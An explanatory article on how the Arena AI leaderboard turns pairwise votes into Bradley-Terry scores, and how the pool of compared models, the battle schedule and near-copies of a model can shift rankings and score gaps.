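# How the pool of compared models shapes arena rankings and the capability gaps drawn from them

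## How votes between pairs of models become a score

Arena is a public website that ranks AI models by popular vote. A visitor types a question, reads two answers without knowing which models wrote them, and picks the better one. Each comparison is called a battle. The company behind the site uses millions of battles to calculate a score for each model and publishes a leaderboard. AI developers cite it widely, and commentators use it to say how far one lab or country trails another. The pool is the set of models whose battles enter the calculation, and it changes nearly every week as new models arrive and old ones stop receiving votes. Researchers and the site's operators disagree about how much the make-up of the pool affects the scores.

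Researchers from a group named LMSYS, many of them at the University of California, Berkeley, opened the site as Chatbot Arena in spring 2023. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) reported in *Chatbot Arena* that by January 2024 some 90,000 users had cast about 240,000 votes on more than 50 models. The project became a company, LMArena, in 2025. It announced $150 million in new funding in January 2026 and shortened its name to Arena later that month. By the end of June, Arena (2026) reported more than 10 million monthly users, 82 million votes and revenue running at $100 million a year. The company sells evaluations to customers including labs that build AI models.

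### From a prompt to a vote

Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026) describes how a battle works. The visitor types any prompt, and Arena draws two models and shows their answers side by side. The visitor can send follow-up prompts to the same pair before voting, and sees the models' names only after the vote. Arena then draws a new pair. In the LMSYS years, according to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of voters' rising standards, the page had four buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. Visitors can also pick two models by name and compare them, but Arena excludes those votes from the rankings, according to its *FAQ*, because the voter knows which model wrote each answer.

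Arena chooses which two models to compare, and it has not chosen all pairs equally often. Chiang and colleagues collected more votes on pairs of similar strength, where the outcome was least certain and each vote gave the most information.

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes several filters that remove votes before scores are calculated. Arena keeps only a limited number of battles for the most common prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes. It also drops conversations in which the user tries to make a model reveal its identity (under 4% of votes) and, since September 2025, votes from people with statistically anomalous voting patterns.

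### The Bradley-Terry model

To get from wins to scores, Arena needs a rule that links the two. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, which the mathematician Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalised in 1952. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, define it by giving each competitor a positive strength. The chance that i beats j is i's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths, so a competitor of strength 3 beats one of strength 1 three times in four. With θ for the natural logarithm of strength, the rule becomes a subtraction:

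ln( P / (1 − P) ) = θᵢ − θⱼ

Here P is the chance that i beats j, and P/(1 − P) is the odds of that win. The log-odds equal the difference between the two models' scores, so the prediction depends on nothing else about them. Adding the same number to every θ leaves every prediction unchanged, so the zero of the scale is arbitrary. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Arena has fixed the scale by setting the score of Mixtral 8x7B, an open model, to 1,114.

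The published numbers are in the hundreds or thousands because Arena borrowed the look of Elo, the rating system of chess. A function from Arena's own notebook, which *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) reproduces, has a scale of 400, a base of 10 and a starting value of 1,000. With R for the displayed Arena score, the chance of a win is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)/400))

A lead of 400 points thus means odds of ten to one. The gaps that people argue over are much smaller.

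| Gap in Arena score | Chance that the higher-scored model wins | Wins in 1,000 battles |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 50.7% | 507 |
| 23 points | 53.3% | 533 |
| 39 points | 55.6% | 556 |
| 103 points | 64.4% | 644 |
| 400 points | 90.9% | 909 |

### Fitting the scores

Arena finds the scores by maximum likelihood. Take any trial set of scores. The formula turns them into a chance for each vote in the record, and the product of all those chances measures how well the scores account for what voters did. A computer adjusts the scores until the product is as large as possible. In practice it works with logarithms, and maximises

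Σ [ y ln P + (1 − y) ln(1 − P) ]

The sum runs over all battles, P is the predicted chance that the first model wins, and y is 1 if that model won and 0 if it lost.

At the maximum, a tiny change in any one score gains nothing, so the slope with respect to each θ is zero. Each battle that model i fights adds to its slope the actual result minus the predicted one: 1 − P for a win, −P for a loss. Setting the total to zero gives

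Σⱼ nᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ = Wᵢ

where nᵢⱼ is the number of battles between i and j, and Wᵢ is the number that i won in all. Each model's predicted wins equal its actual wins.

A model's predicted wins match its actual wins in total, but not necessarily against each opponent. Suppose a model wins 70 of 100 battles against B and 50 of 100 against C. The fitted scores must predict 120 wins for it, but if other battles give B and C similar scores, the prediction may be 63 wins against B and 57 against C. The seven-win error in each pairing is misfit, the difference between a pair's actual win rate and the rate implied by giving each model a single score. When there is misfit, a model's score depends on how heavily each opponent counts in its total.

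Arena therefore has to decide how much weight to give each pair. Chiang and colleagues divided each battle's contribution by the probability of drawing that pair, so that rarely drawn pairs counted as much as common ones. In July 2025 Arena adopted what it described as an improved version, which weights battles in inverse proportion to how often they appear. The condition above then holds for weighted wins. The weighting offsets uneven sampling within the pool, but the average still covers only the pairs the pool contains.

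The Bradley-Terry model has only wins and losses, so ties have to be converted into these. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), the blog post that announced the method, counts a tie as half a win and half a loss. Huang and colleagues describe the equivalent rule in the code, which enters a decisive vote twice and a tie as one win and one loss. The percentages in the table also use this convention, so a model that wins 40 battles in 100, ties 26 and loses 34 has a "win rate" of 53%.

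### What the interval covers

Arena prints a confidence interval next to each score. It used to compute these intervals by bootstrapping, which means refitting the scores on many random resamples of the votes and measuring how much the scores vary. Since July 2025 it has used a formula that gives nearly the same intervals with much less computation.

The interval covers the noise from having a limited number of votes. Chiang and colleagues point out that their interval formula remains usable even if the Bradley-Terry model is wrong. The interval then gives a range for the best-fitting score under a given mix of pairs and votes, which is weaker than a range for a compared model's true strength. A different pool, or different visitors with different prompts, could move the score outside its interval even if the calculation is correct. In simulations by Chiang and colleagues, intervals also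 widened as the number of models rose.

LMArena's published ranking code, *Arena-Rank*, includes a small example that uses one public set of votes. In it, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 1,124 (95% interval 1,118 to 1,131), and an earlier preview of the same model scores 1,098 (1,082 to 1,114).

Since November 2025, Arena has used such intervals to calculate a "rank spread". A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose upper end lies above its own lower end. In the example, only Gemini 2.5 Pro's interval lies wholly above the preview's, so the preview's best rank is 2. Its worst is 6 if we count only the ten models in the printed list. The leaderboard also shows a raw rank, which sorts the models by score and ignores the intervals. The preview's raw rank is 2.

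### Style control

Voters may reward presentation as well as content. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, tried to separate the two by adding terms to the log-odds:

ln( P / (1 − P) ) = θᵢ − θⱼ + b₁z₁ + b₂z₂ + b₃z₃ + b₄z₄

Each z measures how the two answers differ in one feature: length, or the number of headers, bold passages or lists. For length, z is the difference divided by the sum, so answers of 500 and 520 tokens (word fragments) give about 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens give 0.33. A single fit to the votes produces both the b's and the model scores. A style-controlled score therefore estimates how a model would fare if both answers had the same length and formatting.

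Length had by far the largest effect. With the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. Li and colleagues acknowledge a weakness of the method: answer lengths were not randomly assigned. A worked explanation can make an answer both longer and better, so the adjustment may remove credit for some real quality as well as for padding.

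### Why Arena gave up Elo

In its first months Arena used the chess method itself, in its "online" form, which updates the ratings after every game:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − predicted result)

The constant K sets how far one game can move a rating. Because each update starts from the current ratings, the order of the games matters. Suppose two models both start at 1,000 and K is 32. If the first model wins one game and then loses one, it ends at about 998.5 and its opponent at about 1,001.5. If it loses first and then wins, the ratings swap. The Bradley-Terry fit gives the two models equal scores in either case.

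This feature makes sense for chess, because players improve and decline and their recent games are the better guide to their strength. LMSYS, however, had the full record of games in one place, and most of its competitors were fixed models whose strength should not change. It also found the online ratings unstable. For a while it shuffled the games into 1,000 random orders and combined the results, which steadied the ratings but produced confidence intervals that were too wide. It announced the change to Bradley-Terry in December 2023.

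There is also a theoretical reason to prefer the batch fit. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024), in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, note that the online score never settles on the true score, θ∗, whereas the batch fit does "when such a θ∗ exists". LMSYS kept the heading "Arena Elo Rating" in the post that announced the switch to the batch fit, and LMArena still told voters in a later FAQ that each vote updated the scores by Elo.

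### How Arena fits scores today

The current method is a weighted Bradley-Terry fit with extra terms. When LMArena released the Arena-Rank code, it said the code powered all the leaderboards on its site, including the style-controlled ones. Arena has since added an Agent Arena, which ranks models on behaviour recorded during longer tasks, not on preference votes alone.

Arena's scores draw on a larger pool of models than its leaderboard lists. In an August 2025 changelog entry, the company explained that battles against unlisted models, such as those it has retired, still count. These battles carry information about the listed models and make the scores less noisy.

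The other change added a new source of votes. Since March 2026 Arena has converted 10% of its direct chats, in which a visitor talks to a single model, into battles between two randomly drawn models, and in May it began counting those votes. They tend to come from longer and harder prompts and from coding. Voters were also biased toward the answer on the left and toward models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier turns of the chat. Arena added a term for each bias to the fit, much as it does for style. Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026), a running copy of the changelog, lists no further change to how vote-based scores are fitted between early November and 3 December 2026.

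### What has to hold

Fifty models form 1,225 pairs, each with its own win rate, but the Bradley-Terry model gives each compared model only one score, so it has to reproduce all those win rates from 49 free numbers. As Fang and colleagues point out, this means that if A beats B more often than not, and B beats C more often than not, then A's win rate against C must be at least as high as the higher of those two win rates. The Bradley-Terry model therefore can't represent a cycle like the one in rock-paper-scissors, even if voters' preferences form one.

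**The voters and their prompts have to stay the same, as do the AI models.** Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama 2 70B on 30 prompts from each of several topics, with another AI model as judge. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the comparisons on programming games in Python and 53.3% of those on film recommendations. On Arena's scale, those win rates correspond to gaps of roughly 585 and 23 points. Thirty prompts give only a rough estimate, but a difference that large means that a change in what visitors ask can change the scores even if the models stay the same.

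As soon as LMSYS switched methods, it had trouble comparing two versions of GPT-4 that it had begun to score separately. The March 2023 version scored 1,201 and its June successor 1,152. Arena had retired the March version at the end of June, so the two had faced different visitors and partly different opponents. LMSYS could not tell whether users really preferred the March version, so it put that version back online to find out. After about 1,000 new votes, the March version was still doing well.

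**Battles have to link all the models.** Two models that never meet can still be compared through shared opponents or longer chains of opponents. But Fang and colleagues cite a 1957 result by Ford that a unique, finite set of scores exists only if, however one divides the models into two groups, each group contains a model that has beaten some model in the other. For example, a model that has won every battle has no finite score, because raising its score always improves the fit. Meeting Ford's condition guarantees only that the scores exist. If only a handful of battles connect two large groups, the estimated gap between the groups depends entirely on those battles.

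## When adding a model changes the order of the others

If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the make-up of the pool hardly matters. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that with unlimited votes the fit reproduces the true win rate of every pair that voters have compared. If the battles link all the models, those win rates determine every difference in score. Adding a model brings extra votes, which make the other scores more precise through indirect comparisons, but those scores still converge to the same values.

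The same goes for the schedule, meaning the number of battles each pair gets. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critique of Arena's practices, lists unbiased sampling among the assumptions of the Bradley-Terry model. This assumption is necessary for voters and prompts, but not for the choice of pairs. If one score per model explains every win rate, then 10,000 battles between A and B and 100 between B and C give the same scores as an even split, except that C's score is noisier. Apart from noise, the pool and the schedule can change the scores only if there is misfit.

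### What the fit does under misfit

Pukdee and colleagues also work out what happens when no set of scores reproduces all the win rates. Let p be a pair's true win rate, P the rate that the scores imply, and w the share of all votes that go to that pair. With enough votes, the fit picks the scores that minimise

Σ w [ p ln(p/P) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − P)) ]

The sum runs over all pairs that have met. The bracket is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly P predicts votes that follow p. It is zero when P equals p and grows roughly with the square of the error. The fitted scores are a compromise in which an error on a pair with many votes adds more to the sum than the same error on a pair with few. Adding a model to the pool adds terms to the sum, and the old models' scores shift to reduce the errors on the new pairs.

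More votes don't help, because they only bring the estimate closer to the compromise, which still depends on the pairs in the sum and their weights.

### With equal votes, the ranking is a count of wins

If every pair of models has the same number of votes, the fitted scores rank the models by total wins. This is because each model's predicted wins equal its actual wins at the best fit. If A has a higher score than B, the formula gives A a better chance than B against every third model, and a better than even chance against B itself. A's predicted wins therefore exceed B's, so its actual wins must too.

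When every pair of models plays equally often, the Bradley-Terry method ranks them in the same order as their won-lost records. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) proves this for any set of win rates. Sports statisticians have long known the result, and *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* describes it as familiar.

Ranking by total wins is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter ranks all the candidates and gives each one a point for every rival ranked below it. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that a Bradley-Terry fit combines the preferences of people with different tastes by Borda count.

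Adding a candidate with no chance of winning can change who wins under the Borda count, a well-known weakness of the method. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) explains the mechanism, which can be shown with five voters. Three prefer B to A and two prefer A to B, so B wins. When C is added, the three rank the candidates B, A, C and the two rank them A, C, B. With 2 points for first place, 1 for second and 0 for third, A gets 7 points, B gets 6 and C gets 2. A now wins, although no voter has changed their preference between A and B. The two voters who like A best put C between A and B, which doubled the lead they gave A from one point each to two.

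Arena's weighting of battles brings its ranking close to a Borda count. The two would match exactly only if every pair of models had been compared in battles. Weighting cannot make up for missing pairs, such as a new model and one that Arena retired before the new model arrived.

### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

The five-voter election violates a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Writers on choice and voting use the name for several conditions, which are easy to confuse.

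The psychologist Duncan Luce proposed in 1959 that when a person picks from a menu, the odds of choosing A over B stay the same whatever else is on offer. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) shows how this condition can fail. Suppose people choose "dog" and "cat" equally often as their favourite pet. If we add "feline" as a third option, the standard choice model, which assumes Luce's condition, predicts that each word will be chosen a third of the time. In that prediction, "dog" falls from a half to a third just because cats now have two names, but people who prefer dogs would presumably still choose "dog". Arena voters see only two answers at a time, so their votes can't show whether the condition holds.

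The Bradley-Terry model implies that odds multiply along a chain of models, a testable consequence that *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) calls the product rule. If A beats B 55% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the odds are 1.22 and 1.5. Their product is 1.83, so A should beat C 64.7% of the time. A set of win rates fits the Bradley-Terry model exactly if and only if it obeys this rule along every chain.

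A third condition, from the economist Kenneth Arrow, concerns the method of ranking and not the voters. It requires the order of A and B to depend only on how people compare A with B. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) applies this condition to benchmarks made up of many tasks. A ranking by average win rate fails it, because a model's average depends on which opponents are included. A method that counts the tasks on which A does at least as well as B satisfies it. But these head-to-head majorities can form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, and then they give no ranking.

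A ranking based on the Bradley-Terry model can violate Arrow's condition even though the model assumes the product rule. Once the scores are fixed, the predicted chance that A beats B does not depend on C. But the scores are fitted to the votes on every pair, including those with C. These votes all imply the same gap between A and B only if the product rule holds in the data. Otherwise, the fitted gap is a compromise between the different gaps they imply.

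### An example with four models

Suppose three models have 100 decisive votes per pair. A beats B in 55% of their battles and C in 70%, and B beats C in 60%. In total, A wins 125 battles, B 105 and C 70. The fit puts A about 48 points ahead of B.

The votes between A and B alone imply that A leads B by 35 points. A's 70% win rate against C corresponds to a lead of 147 points over C, and B's 60% to a lead of 70, so the battles with C imply that A leads B by 77 points. The fitted lead is 48 points, closer to the direct result.

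D now joins the pool, again with 100 votes per pair. A beats D in 55% of their battles, B beats D in 80%, and C and D are even. The totals are now 180 wins for A, 185 for B, 120 for C and 115 for D. B moves into first place, about 9 points ahead of A.

If the number of battles between B and D drops from 100 to 25 and B still wins 80% of them, A leads again, by about 18 points, when every vote counts the same.

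| Pair | Actual win rate of the first model | Fitted, without D | Fitted, with D | Fitted, with a quarter of the B–D votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 55% | 56.9% | 48.7% | 52.6% |
| A against C | 70% | 68.1% | 65.1% | 64.9% |
| B against C | 60% | 61.9% | 66.3% | 62.5% |
| A against D | 55% | – | 66.3% | 62.5% |
| B against D | 80% | – | 67.4% | 60.1% |
| C against D | 50% | – | 51.3% | 47.4% |
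| A's lead over B | 35 points | 48 points | −9 points | 18 points |

No win rate changed at any stage. A beats each of the other three models more often than not, but ranks second in the full pool because B beats D by a much wider margin than A does. Their results against D imply that B is 206 points better than A, while their direct battles put A 35 points ahead, and the fitted ratings are a compromise between the two.

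B's 9-point lead would disappear if D left the pool, and a large sample would not reveal this. With 100,000 votes per pair, the sampling error on the lead would be less than 2 points either way, so the lead would look secure.

The last column shows the effect of the schedule. A and B tie exactly when B and D meet two-thirds as often as every other pair. Arena's weighting removes this effect by counting each of the 25 votes between B and D four times, which puts B back in front by 9 points. The weighting can't remove the effect of D's presence, and it reflects a choice to count every opponent equally towards a model's score, however weak or unusual.

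Battles that involve neither A nor B can also change the order of A and B. *On the additivity of preference aggregation methods* (2015) studies the requirement that they should not, and finds that only a plain count of results meets it among the ranking methods it discusses. In the example, the results between C and D can't change the order of A and B if every pair has equal weight, but they can with the unweighted short schedule. If C beat D in more than about 84% of their battles instead of half, B would overtake A, because B met C much more often than D, and C would then be the stronger of the two.

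Tang and colleagues show that the fit recovers the right order, even if the Bradley-Terry model is false, when every pair has equally many votes and the win rates are strongly transitive. Strong transitivity means that the better of two models does at least as well as the other against every opponent. A, B and C satisfy this condition, but adding D breaks it, because A beats B and yet does worse than B against D. With unequal votes, the fit can get the order wrong even when the win rates are strongly transitive.

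### Where misfit comes from

The example contains no cycle, since A beats everyone and B beats both C and D. A pool can have plenty of misfit without cycles, though they are the most striking kind.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), which studies AI models' own choices, draws three explanations for apparent cycles from research on voting. The options may differ in several respects, the errors in judging them may be correlated, or the data may combine several orderings that are each consistent. The first and third are easy to imagine on Arena.

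**Models are good at different things.** Suppose half of all prompts ask for code and half for prose, and the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly within each half. P is 400 points better than Q at code and equal to it at prose. Q is equal to R at code and 400 points better at prose. Over all prompts, P beats Q 70.5% of the time, and Q beats R at the same rate. The product rule then predicts that P beats R 85% of the time, but P actually wins 91% because it is 400 points better than R at both tasks. One score per model can therefore predict the results within each task but not over a mixture of tasks like the one on Arena's main leaderboard.

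Voters with different preferences can produce a cycle, and three voters are enough, as *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) points out. If one ranks the models A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the last C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. The fit can only give the three models equal scores.

*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives a case without a cycle. In it, 60% of voters rank six models from a to f, and the other 40% rank them in exactly the reverse order. Each model then beats every later one 60% of the time. Given 60% for each step, the product rule predicts that a beats c 69% of the time, so the win rates don't fit the rule. The resulting ranking is a, b, c, d, e, f, which puts f last although it is the favourite of 40% of voters. The paper also constructs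 a public with the same win rates in which every voter's favourite is a, b or c, so pairwise votes alone cannot distinguish the two publics.

Voters may also find some differences harder to see than others. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models a voter with limited attention, who may barely notice a large difference in quality if checking it takes effort. In one example, A beats both B and C about 60% of the time, while B beats C 88% of the time because the difference between them is obvious. If each pair gets the same number of votes, B ranks above A, although A is the best model. Without C, A would lead B by about 70 points.

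Arena's votes are not enough to determine which of these causes has the largest effect. Closely related models also break the product rule in a systematic way, which needs separate treatment.

### How large misfit is on Arena

Tang and colleagues tested the Bradley-Terry model on 1.49 million Arena battles among 129 AI models by checking whether extra information about a pair improves the fit more than chance would, which should not happen if one score per model is enough. Their standard test did not reject the Bradley-Terry model on Arena data, but a version with different extra information did (p = 0.001). They also rejected it for chess, tennis, Go and four other games, each time with stronger evidence than for Arena.

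Xing measured the misfit in a smaller release of 57,477 battles. After excluding ties and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes, 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes remained. Xing then split the pairs' log-odds into a part that one score per model can represent and a remainder, made up of inconsistencies around loops of models, that such scores can't. The remainder was 4.2% of the total. Chance alone produces some remainder, so Xing simulated the votes 2,000 times from a fitted Bradley-Terry model. The remainder averaged 2.5% in these simulations and reached 4.2% in only 0.8% of them. The excess over chance was largest for coding prompts.

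After allowing for noise, Xing estimates that using one score per model loses 0.0013 bits per vote, compared with the one bit carried by a fair coin toss. For models that are not too unequal, that loss corresponds to a typical error of about two percentage points in a pair's win rate, such as a fitted rate of 50% when the true rate is 52%. That is about 14 points on Arena's scale.

Bakshi and colleagues provide a check on this figure. In votes from April 2023 to August 2024, the results of pairs varied 1.71 times as much as chance would produce, compared with 1.13 times in a 2025 release. The second release had far fewer votes per pair, so more noise hid the misfit, and the drop need not mean that the misfit shrank. A rough calculation that allows for the number of votes again gives a typical error of about two percentage points in both releases. Part of that error could come from changes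 over time or from people who voted repeatedly.

*Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) examined 244,978 Arena battles among 57 models for triples in which one model won most of its battles against a second, and the second won most of its battles against a third. Bradley-Terry ranked the three models in that order in 77.29% of these triples. Elo did so in 68.24%, and the other two methods tested did so less often than Elo.

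Daynauth and colleagues' count treats a majority of 51% like one of 90%, so it doesn't show that nearly a quarter of Arena's results contradict its ranking. A model with a true win rate of 51% against another will lose the majority of 100 decisive battles nearly four times in ten, so the ranking may be correct even when it disagrees with such a result. They separately tested the data for inconsistency and found nothing statistically significant. Their percentage is useful for comparing ranking methods on the same votes, but it includes both disagreements caused by a method's poor fit and those caused by chance.

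Fleisig and colleagues measured the effect on ranks using about 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models. For each model, they searched for the family of other models whose presence most changed its position relative to the rest. Including or excluding that family shifted models by one to four places. Adding only Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which appeared in the most battles, moved six models up by one to three places.

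They compared these shifts with the effect of removing the same number of battles at random. Random removal explained some of the movement, but for 38% of models, adding or removing one other model gave a bigger boost than any of five random removals. This suggests that the Bradley-Terry model doesn't fit the data, with two reservations. First, five random removals are few to compare with the most effective model out of dozens. Second, random removal takes a few battles from every pair, whereas removing one model takes away all the battles that linked others through it, which can add noise even if the Bradley-Terry model is true. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, also found that removing an influential model can reorder many others.

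### When misfit is too small to matter

The misfit on Arena seems to matter little for predicting votes. Tang and colleagues had several rating systems predict each battle from the ones before it. One system kept a separate win rate for every pair, over 8,000 numbers for 129 models, and could represent any cycle. Its average prediction error was 0.6619, against 0.6607 for ordinary Elo and 0.6611 for a system with several numbers per model. The extra numbers didn't improve predictions because the departures from one score per model were small and the noise in each pair's record was large. Bakshi and colleagues likewise found that rating methods built to capture cycles hardly improved predictions on new votes, and that their own correction for related models barely changed the order of the leaderboard.

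For the gap between two particular models, the size of the pool makes a great difference. Xing shows that when win rates are not too far from even, the fit behaves like an average of log-odds. If every pair has equal weight, a simple approximation follows for what happens when D joins:

change in A's lead over B ≈ (A's lead over D − B's lead over D − A's old lead over B) / number of models in the new pool

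The leads over D are the ones implied by the direct win rates. In the four-model example, the estimated change is (35 − 241 − 48)/4, or about −64 points. This would put B roughly 15 points ahead, compared with the exact lead of 9. The estimate is off because a win rate of 80% is not close to 50%. If the same D were the hundredth model in a pool, the change would be about 2.5 points.

D is an extreme case. If A's and B's results against a new model each had the typical error of 14 points, in unrelated directions, the new model would shift the gap between A and B by about 0.2 points in a pool of 100. Adding one ordinary model would therefore not reverse a lead of 5 points, let alone one of 50 or 100.

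The shifts add up when many new models move the gap in the same direction. Ten models with D's record in a pool of 100 would move the gap between A and B by about 25 points. A family of similar models from one lab could have this effect, even if each model changed little on its own. The approximation assumes that every pair has been compared, but only 74 of the 496 possible pairs among Xing's 32 models had 100 decisive votes. When two models have few opponents in common, each of those opponents has more influence on the gap.

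Ranks are less stable than scores because a small change in score can swap models that are nearly tied. Fleisig and colleagues found that models just below a cluster of slightly higher-scoring models were the easiest to move up by adding copies of other models. A move of three or four places in such a cluster may amount to only a few points, so it is weak evidence that one model is much better than another.

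## Near-copies of a model

Labs usually enter several versions of a model on Arena, including dated releases, different sizes and successive generations, and these versions tend to write alike. An old objection in choice theory predicts that such near-copies will break the rule of one score per model in a particular way. In November 2026, Bakshi and colleagues tested that prediction on Arena's votes.

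### The red bus and the blue bus

The economist Gérard Debreu raised the objection in a 1960 review of Luce's book. His example used two recordings of the same piece of music, which later writers replaced with buses. Suppose commuters choose a car and a blue bus equally often, and the bus company adds a red bus that differs only in colour. Luce's condition gives each option a third of the commuters, as it did with "dog", "cat" and "feline". More plausibly, as Blavatskyy (2023) describes, the car keeps its half and the red bus takes half of the blue bus's share.

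*Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization* (Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer, 2014) gives an example with three buses of different colours and a train. Commuters choose any one bus over the train 60% of the time. If all four are on offer, Luce's rule gives each bus 27% of the choices and the train 18%. But if commuters don't care about colour, the train keeps its 40% and the buses get 20% each.

Debreu's objection also applies to choices between two options. Suppose the red bus is slightly cheaper than the blue bus but otherwise much the same. Nearly everyone will pick the red bus over the blue one. The small saving hardly matters against the car, because people choose between a bus and a car on comfort, speed and habit. One score per option can't reproduce both results, since the buses do almost equally well against the car but the red bus is a clear favourite over the blue one.

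Arena shows voters only two answers at a time, so a near-copy can't split the vote as two similar candidates do in an election. Therefore, only this prediction about pairs applies directly to Arena.

### How voters judge relatives

Bakshi and colleagues used 1.8 million battles among 129 models, from April 2023 to August 2024. Before looking at any votes, they labelled each pair as two versions of one model (such as the March and June 2023 releases of GPT-4), two sizes of one generation (such as Llama 3 8B and 70B), two generations from one lab, or unrelated. They then added a multiplier, k, to the Bradley-Terry formula:

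ln( P / (1 − P) ) = k (θᵢ − θⱼ)

For unrelated pairs, k is fixed at 1. A k above 1 means votes are more lopsided than the score gap implies. At k = 1.37, a predicted win rate of 55% becomes 57%, and 70% becomes 76%.

| Relation | Pairs, 2023–24 | k with ties dropped (95% interval) | k with ties as half wins | k in the 2025 release, ties dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 17 | 1.37 (1.20 to 1.76) | 1.19 | 1.24 |
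| Sizes of one generation | 49 | 1.26 (1.14 to 1.34) | 1.10 | 1.15 |
| Other models from one lab | 119 | 1.12 (1.01 to 1.19) | 1.06 | 1.17 |

The multiplier is larger for more closely related models, as expected from Debreu's argument. For example, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their 7,797 decisive battles, while their results against other models implied a win rate of 60.3%. On Arena's scale, the gap is 105 points based on the direct votes and 73 based on the indirect ones. Sampling error on the direct win rate is only about half a percentage point.

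A simpler check that doesn't require fitting a multiplier gave a similar result. For each pair, Bakshi and colleagues compared the direct log-odds with the log-odds implied by results against shared opponents. If the product rule holds, the two should rise together with a slope of 1. The slope was 0.99 for unrelated pairs, 1.28 for versions, 1.23 for sizes and 1.10 for other models from one lab.

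Related models also tie more often. Voters called a tie in 44% of battles between versions of the same model and 43% of those between sizes, compared with 35% between unrelated models. So voters either see no difference between near-copies or pick the better one more consistently than usual. Arena counts a tie as half a win, so the extra ties cancel about half or more of the effect in its own scores (fourth column of the table).

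Timing doesn't seem to explain the effect. Arena gives a new model many battles soon after launch, often against its predecessor, so siblings may meet each other under different conditions than they meet other opponents. But the multipliers hardly changed when Bakshi and colleagues gave every model a separate score for each week, and dropping each model's first four weeks raised the multiplier for versions to 1.64. Unrelated models that arrived within two weeks of each other had a multiplier of 0.99, so launching close together doesn't make votes more decisive. The multipliers also stayed above 1 for coding prompts, for other prompts, for English alone and when any one model family was removed.

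The evidence from 2025 is weaker. That release has 135,634 votes on 53 newer models, about a thirteenth as many votes as the older log. Its three multipliers are jointly higher than chance would explain (p = 0.004), but each is uncertain on its own. When the analysis keeps only pairs with at least 50 decisive votes, as in the older log, the interval for versions runs from 0.97 to 2.37. The newer votes support the claim that there is an effect, but not that it is strongest for versions.

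### Why similar answers give decisive votes

The psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 theory of comparisons explains the pattern. It assumes that an option's appeal on any occasion is its score plus random noise, and that the option with more appeal wins. Two models that share training data and habits will tend to please or annoy the same voter on the same prompt. Their noise is correlated and largely cancels when the voter compares them, so the gap between their scores decides more of the votes.

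Let ρ be the correlation between the noise of two related models, and ρ₀ the correlation for unrelated ones. If all models have equally large noise, then

k = √( (1 − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ) )

For versions, k is 1.37 and k² is 1.88, so 1 − ρ must equal (1 − ρ₀)/1.88. If the noise of unrelated models is uncorrelated (ρ₀ = 0), ρ is 1 − 1/1.88, or 0.47. If it has a correlation of 0.3 (ρ₀ = 0.3), ρ is 1 − 0.7/1.88, or 0.63. As ρ approaches 1, k grows without limit and the slightly better copy's win rate approaches 100%. The formula is exact for normally distributed noise and approximate for the Bradley-Terry model.

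Arena's votes don't show these correlations directly, but ratings from another dataset do. In PRISM, 1,396 people rated answers from 21 chatbots, with up to four answers on one screen. After Bakshi and colleagues subtracted each model's average rating, the correlation was 0.50 between two versions of a model and 0.14 between unrelated models. With these values, the formula gives a k of 1.31, close to Arena's 1.37. The agreement is encouraging but rests on only two pairs of versions, and for different sizes of a model the same calculation gives 1.08, well below Arena's 1.26.

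*Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) describes a related economic model by Paulo Natenzon, in which noise is more correlated for similar options and people choose less randomly when a comparison is easier. Models of this kind rule out cycles but allow a new version to beat its predecessor 57% of the time, the predecessor to beat a rival 51% of the time, and the new version to beat that rival only 56% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that last figure would have to be at least 57%.

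Xing's explanation, limited attention, fits less well here. If voters overlooked the small differences between near-copies, their votes should be less decisive than the scores imply. Inattention might explain the extra ties, but not the lopsided results in the other battles.

The wording and layout of answers may matter more than their meaning. In the 2025 release, pairs of models that used more similar words had more decisive votes, and once the analysis included wording, family labels added almost no predictive power. In a smaller 2024 release, similar formatting was the best single predictor, and family labels still improved the prediction. Similarity of meaning was a weaker predictor in both releases. Related models write alike because of their shared origin, so these results don't establish that similar wording itself causes decisive votes.

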